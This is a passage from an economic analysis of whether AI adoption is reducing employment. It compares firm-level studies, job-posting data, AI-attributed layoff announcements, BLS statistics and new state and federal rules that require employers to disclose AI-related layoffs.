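Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations whether they used AI chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. They linked the answers to official employment and pay records through December 2024. Young workers' employment had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not drive the decline. Total employment, hiring and departures changed no differently at those workplaces than at others. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which helps explain why employers didn't need fewer people.

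The Danish evidence seriously challenges the idea that adoption itself reduces junior hiring, because asking workers whether they use chatbots is more direct than inferring it from job ads. But about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so AI was in use at the comparison workplaces too. Adopters and non-adopters could both have hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve. The records also end before AI agents were widely used.

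### Why the results for junior staff differ

| Study | Definition of adopter | Data through | Result at adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertised for someone to introduce generative AI | March 2025 | Junior employment about 9% lower; no break in senior growth |
| Liu and Webber | Asked for AI skills in ads, or belonged to an industry with more AI use | November 2025 | No drop in total postings |
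| Kharazian and colleagues | Spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months | February 2026 | Employment 10% higher at top spenders; no significant change at others |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Encouraged staff to use chatbots (Denmark) | December 2024 | No change in employment, including early-career jobs |

The two American studies that disagree about junior staff looked at very different firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters had 546 employees on average and were advertising for specialists. A 27-person startup that pays for coding tools has few routine junior jobs to eliminate and may be hiring its first salespeople. Both studies took their headcounts from Revelio, so the source of the employment data cannot be the main reason they disagree.

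But size is not the whole explanation. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) also identifies adopters from job ads for AI integrators. In July it reported that headcount had grown 27% more at adopters than at other firms since October 2022. Senior headcount had grown 31% more. Junior headcount had grown 6% more, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger had found a decline. Revelio cautions that adopters were growing faster before they adopted.

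The definition of an adopter may favor growing firms, because a company that posts thousands of jobs has more chances to post one that mentions AI. Indeed Hiring Lab found in January that half of the top 1% of firms by number of postings had mentioned AI in at least one, compared with almost 6% of all firms. As the data extend further into 2026, firms that have kept hiring are more likely to qualify as adopters. Both the tracker and Hosseini and Lichtinger's study show that senior staff did better than junior staff at adopters. It is still unsettled whether adopters have fewer junior staff than they would have had without AI.

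None of the American studies is well suited to detecting job losses at the very largest adopters, where finance chiefs expected most of the losses. Hosseini and Lichtinger left about 800 of the largest firms out of their main analysis, although adding them back did not change the main result. More importantly, the studies estimate the effect at an average firm, so like an unweighted survey of executives, they count a small firm as much as a large one. A 5% cut at one adopter with 100,000 employees would eliminate 5,000 jobs, more than the entire implied gain at Ramp's high spenders.

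### Software postings and the gap between occupations

Job ads provide more current data than any of these studies, but two sets of 2026 figures seem to contradict each other. In July, Indeed Hiring Lab reported that US ads for software developers had risen almost 15% since late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, while ads for all jobs had fallen 7%. In September, Revelio Labs reported that ads in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 29% since October 2022 relative to ads in the least exposed fifth.

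Both can be true because Indeed measured recent growth and Revelio measured the distance from a 2022 starting point. Suppose ads for exposed and other jobs both stood at 100 in 2022, and by early 2025 exposed ads had fallen to 60 while the others were unchanged. The gap is 40%. If exposed ads then rise 15%, to 69, and the others fall 7%, to 93, the gap is still

$$1 - \frac{69}{93} \approx 26\%$$

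Indeed's figures follow this pattern. Even after the rebound, software job ads were 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while job ads overall were at about their February 2020 level.

Across occupations, Indeed found that ads for the most exposed jobs generally rebounded the most in the year to May 2026. Revelio's figures for July appear to show the gap widening by 8.6 percentage points over the previous year, to 40%, before it shrank to 29% in two months. A change that fast more likely reflects noise in the ads than a sudden change in what AI can do. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reported in May that the gap had stabilized after 2023. The three sources use different ads or different ways of comparing occupations, so the recent direction is uncertain, but all of them show that ads for exposed jobs have fallen relative to ads for less exposed jobs since 2022.

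The rebound in software job ads is also of limited help to graduates. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software ads in the year to May 2026, and 37% of the increase came from jobs with AI in the title. Across all occupations, Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior ads had risen 13.5% since January 2025 while entry-level ads had fallen 6.3%. Entry-level jobs make up 46% of ads and senior jobs 14%. Ads also don't always lead to hires, and Revelio finds that the number of ads per hire has been rising for six years.

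### What was available in February 2026

During the February dispute, only two of the four adopter studies were public. Hosseini and Lichtinger had released their US study in August 2025 and presented it the next month at Brynjolfsson's Stanford lab. Humlum and Vestergaard had published an earlier version of their Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, in 2025. The US study found that adopters were hiring fewer juniors, while the Danish study found that they weren't, and neither showed a fall in total employment.

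The later work somewhat strengthened the economists' claim about total employment, mainly because Liu and Webber found no drop in job postings across a very large number of firms. The 10% growth at Ramp's high spenders adds little support, since those firms were few, small and already expanding. The newer results also made it less clear that AI had reduced junior hiring than it had looked from Hosseini and Lichtinger's study alone, but they did not show that something else caused the decline in that study.

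## Whether the layoff announcements and the national figures conflict

Employers attributed 54,836 planned job cuts to AI in 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employers laid off or discharged 21.2 million workers that year, or about 58,000 a day. The year's AI-attributed cuts were slightly fewer than the layoffs and discharges on an average day, so the announcements and the national figures need not conflict. The February coverage mostly left out this comparison.

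### How large the announced cuts are

| | 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-attributed job cuts | 54,836 | 142,393 |
| All layoffs and discharges | 21.2 million | about 18.7 million |
| AI-attributed cuts relative to layoffs | 0.26% | about 0.76% |
| Payroll employment in October | 158.4 million | 159.2 million |
| AI-attributed cuts relative to payroll employment | 0.035% | 0.089% |

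The 2026 layoff figure is based on an assumed 1.7 million layoffs a month, the number the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for July. The bureau reported 1.6 million for January and 1.8 million for June.

If every AI-attributed cut was real, the employees left at once and no other employer hired anyone as a result, total employment would have been about 0.03% lower at the end of 2025. The cuts announced in the next eleven months would have reduced it by another 0.09%. CFi.CN reported a cumulative total of 214,218 cuts since 2023, which would equal 0.13% of total employment.

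Official surveys can't detect effects this small. Job cuts attributed to AI were highest in May 2026, at 38,579, less than a third of the smallest payroll change that the employer survey can distinguish from zero. A monthly change in national layoffs must be about 237,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026). The bureau revised its estimate of December 2025 layoffs down by 96,000, more than all the cuts that employers had attributed to AI that year.

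Even over a full year, the margin of error in the payroll estimate is about twice the AI-attributed cuts of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimated that payrolls grew by 496,000 in the year to September, plus or minus 281,000.

The announced cuts look bigger beside net job growth, which was only 181,000 in 2025. Adding back all 54,836 cuts that employers blamed on AI would raise that to about 236,000, still far below the 1.46 million of 2024. These cuts also explain little of the rise in layoffs and discharges, which was 1.2 million in 2025, more than twenty times as large.

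Flat national employment is therefore not evidence that a particular company was AI-washing. The 112,713 AI-attributed cuts covered in an October Human Resources Director article were 0.07% of payroll employment, so the labor data would have looked the same even if AI had caused every one of them. The article's headline nonetheless said "the labor data isn't buying it." Lightcast economist Elena Magrini, quoted in the article, made the narrower, better-supported claim that the data show no replacement of workers "en masse."

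Even if Block, Dow and all the other companies proved that software had taken over every job they cut, that would not refute Gimbel's statement that there were no major macroeconomic effects.

This arithmetic limits only the effect of the *announced* cuts. All the job cuts that Challenger counted in 2025, for any reason, equaled less than 6% of the year's layoffs and discharges, and no national source records employers' reasons for the rest. If AI caused 1% of the other 20 million, about 200,000 people lost their jobs to it, more than three times the number of announced cuts attributed to AI. The announcements can't rule out 1%, though even that may be too high, because most of those layoffs were probably in businesses such as construction and restaurants, where AI does little of the work.

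### Cuts that come late, abroad or not at all

Challenger counts planned job cuts, which may reduce US employment by less than the headline number or take years to carry out. If Procter & Gamble accounts for about 15,000 of November's announced cuts and spreads them evenly over four years, it will eliminate roughly 300 jobs a month. The company could also slow the plan, or drop it if sales recover.

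Some of the announced job cuts may be outside the United States. Challenger seems to have counted nearly all of the cuts that Dow announced in January, although Dow has plants in many countries. Ohio's total for November suggests that Challenger also assigned most of Procter & Gamble's cuts to the company's headquarters state, regardless of where the jobs were.

State layoff notices generally list the site, the number of people affected and the date, and many companies break down their workforce by region in their annual reports. A researcher could add up the job cuts listed in the notices a company filed in the two years after an announcement and compare the total with the number it announced. If the total fell short, the company may have abandoned the plan, or it may have let people leave without replacing them. Its later headcount would help show which.

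National layoff figures can't show whether employers carried out the cuts they announced. Announced cuts surged in October 2025, when employers attributed 31,039 of them to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that actual layoffs then fell, from 1.89 million that month to 1.66 million in November and 1.67 million in December. Companies may have carried out few of the announced cuts, or they may have carried out all of them while other employers laid off fewer people.

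### Hiring by other employers

Total employment can also stay steady or grow because other employers are hiring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that in the year to September 2026, the information industry lost 120,000 jobs and financial activities lost 107,000, while private education and health services gained 516,000. All three changes are well outside their margins of error. Even if AI caused all 227,000 losses in information and finance, education and health gained more than twice as many jobs.

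The figures don't show that AI caused those losses. Professional and business services, which also employ many people in exposed occupations, gained 123,000 jobs over the same year. The figures also don't show that hospitals and schools hired the people who lost jobs at software companies and banks. A laid-off programmer is unlikely to become a nurse within a few months, so total employment can be stable while the people affected are much worse off.

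Researchers would have to follow individuals to learn whether people who left companies that had blamed AI found other jobs, how long it took and what they earned. Records that link workers to employers, like those Tucker used to study early-career hiring, could show this. If most were soon working at similar pay, the layoffs would have had little effect on total employment, even if the announcements were entirely truthful.

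### Jobs lost without layoffs

The announcements might overstate the net loss of jobs because of delayed plans and hiring elsewhere. They could also understate it, because a company can use AI to shrink without laying anyone off. SIEPR reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and positions that companies decide not to fill than in layoffs.

Americans quit 38.0 million jobs in 2025. If employers had left 1% of those jobs unfilled because of AI, 380,000 jobs would have disappeared, about seven times the number of job cuts attributed to AI.

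Hiring fell by 1.5 million in 2025, to 63.0 million. But quits also fell, by 1.3 million, which left fewer vacancies to refill. The drop in hiring is therefore not evidence that employers were holding back because of AI. Company personnel records would be much better evidence, since they show which positions a company left empty and whether it had introduced software for that work. Without them, researchers have to compare groups of workers, as the Stanford team did when it traced the decline in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI to lower hiring.

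### Cutting ahead of AI, or to pay for it

A company that cuts staff before its software is ready at first reduces employment just as much as one whose software already works. But if the software never takes over the work, the company must later rehire, pay contractors or leave the work undone. Outsiders can therefore best judge whether the software took over from the company's job ads and headcount a year or two after the layoffs. If replacing a person takes 18 to 24 months, as Gownder estimates, the time to check Dow, which announced its cuts in January 2026, would be between mid-2027 and early 2028.

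Rehiring would show that executives had been wrong, but not necessarily dishonest. To show that they never expected AI to do the work, someone would need internal plans or emails from before the layoffs, which usually become public only through lawsuits or leaks.

Some companies cut staff to free up money for AI, as SIEPR notes and as most analysts believed Amazon did. That money supports jobs elsewhere, and construction figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics fit this account. Between October 2025 and October 2026, nonresidential builders and specialty contractors added about 135,000 jobs, while residential ones lost about 40,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, also credits AI investment with helping manufacturing employment grow.

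The 135,000 new construction jobs nearly equal the 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026. The match is a coincidence, since nonresidential construction includes hospitals and factories as well as data centers, and much of the spending on AI goes to imported equipment. Still, hiring in one part of the AI boom could easily offset job losses from another in the national total. A company's accounts can show whether its spending on data centers rose as its payroll fell, but not whether the savings paid for the data centers. Budget documents would again be more convincing evidence of that.

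### The fall in announced cuts in 2026

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in 2026 through November, 41% fewer than the 1,170,821 announced in the same period of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. More than half of the decrease came from government, where announced cuts fell 92%, to 23,794, after the federal downsizing of 2025. The overall decrease therefore does not by itself show that AI was not causing much harm.

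The 92% implies that government cuts through November 2025 were about

$$\frac{23{,}794}{1 - 0.92} \approx 297{,}000$$

Without government, announced cuts fell from about 873,000 to 669,000, or 23%. Because Challenger rounded the 92%, the true decline could be between 22% and 25%. Excluding government does not remove all the effects of the downsizing, because both totals still include cuts at federal contractors and at nonprofits that lost grants. Announced cuts fell 77% in both retail and warehousing, and together those declines equal about two-thirds of the remaining decrease.

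AI-attributed cuts rose by about 88,000 over the same period. If none of the AI-attributed cuts were in government, private employers' cuts for all other reasons fell by roughly 36%, from about 819,000 to 526,000. AI may have begun to eliminate more jobs while other pressures on companies eased, or companies may have started to blame AI for cuts they would have explained differently a year earlier.

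The technology figures give some reason to suspect the second possibility. Through November, technology companies announced about 25,000 more job cuts than a year earlier, and financial technology companies about 11,000 more. Their combined increase of about 36,000 is well short of the 88,000 increase in AI-attributed cuts. Yet Andy Challenger said in July that AI-related cuts outside technology were limited. If most of the increase in AI-attributed cuts came from these two industries, their cuts for other reasons must have fallen by tens of thousands.

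Relabeling would produce that pattern, but so would companies finishing their correction of pandemic over-hiring just as AI tools became good enough to replace people. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the totals. They could learn more by comparing the explanations that the same companies gave for successive rounds of layoffs, such as Block's in 2025 and 2026.

### The job market in autumn 2026

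The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that employers added 165,000 jobs in October and that unemployment was 4.1%. The November report, published on December 4, showed a loss of 6,000 jobs. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%.

| 2026 | Change in payroll jobs, latest estimate | Unemployment rate |
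|---|---|---|
| September | +3,000 | 4.2% |
| October | +144,000 | 4.1% |
| November | −6,000 | 4.0% |

The revised job figures come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the bureau's data. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month over the three months, almost the same as the 48,000 average for the year to September. The November figure was 96,000 below expectations, but that gap is smaller than the survey's margin of error for a single month, so it is weak evidence of a sudden change.

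November's job losses were also not concentrated in work that AI can do. Rainey reports that leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and that transportation and warehousing lost 13,000. Health care added 17,000, fewer than in previous months.

Unemployment fell in November partly because about 178,000 people left the labor force. Rainey adds that the labor force shrank by a million over the year, but that comparison is misleading because the survey switched to new population estimates in January 2026. The switch could explain the whole decline.

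Even so, a low unemployment rate is weak evidence that AI has not affected demand for workers. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called the November report "awesomely strong" because he thought the economy could not add many jobs when nearly everyone who wanted one was employed. He may be right, but a shortage of workers would also make any reduction in hiring caused by AI harder to see in the unemployment rate.

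Job openings are more informative because they reflect what employers want. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) described a solid labor market. As a share of all jobs, filled and unfilled, openings were 4.6%, up from a low of 4.0% in December 2025. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) found that finance and professional services, which many people consider vulnerable to AI, led the October increase. Professional and business services had also added 269,000 jobs since October 2025. This counts against a general decline in office hiring. But the hiring rate had not risen along with openings, and the figures don't separate jobs for graduates from jobs for experienced staff.

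### Asking employers on official forms

Employers planning a large layoff in New York must notify the state in advance. Since March 2025 the notice form has included a question on whether technological innovation or automation is a reason for the layoff and, if so, what kind of technology is involved. By early 2026 none of the companies that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had answered yes.

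For Amazon, the answer fits Jassy's statement that the October 2025 cuts were not really driven by AI. More generally, the absence of any yes answers suggests that few large layoffs in New York happened because software had already taken over the work. It is weaker evidence that the companies were honest. A company that cut staff to pay for data centers, or because it expected AI to help later, could mention AI to investors and still truthfully answer no on the form. Companies also have reasons to avoid answering yes, since employees, unions and reporters could find that answer on record.

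The notices are still useful because they name the company, so anyone can compare what an employer told the state with what it told investors about the same layoff. The surveys of executives don't allow this because they are anonymous. If a company told shareholders that AI was already doing the work of the people it was dismissing and then answered no on the notice, the contradiction would be good evidence of AI-washing.

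Other states have begun to ask employers similar questions. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, counted three states with such rules in December. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's on September 30, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), an analysis by the employment law firm Littler. The law requires employers to disclose more when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure. It does not change the penalties, the 60-day notice period or the size of layoff that triggers a notice. California employers announced 137,050 job cuts through November, a fifth of the national total, so the new notices could cover far more of the layoffs in dispute than New York's do.

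Layoff notices don't include jobs that companies never filled. New York's legislature tried to address this in June 2026 by passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). The bill, the AI Labor Information Act, was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in late August, when its sponsors and labor leaders urged her to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

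In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill that goes further, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had decided not to fill because of it. The department would publish the results.

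The question about unfilled positions is the most valuable part, because no national source regularly collects that information. But the answers would still be employers' guesses, as in the surveys of executives. The reports would be more reliable if the department required companies to name the software and the tasks it had taken over, and checked the reported numbers against the payroll records that employers already file for unemployment insurance.
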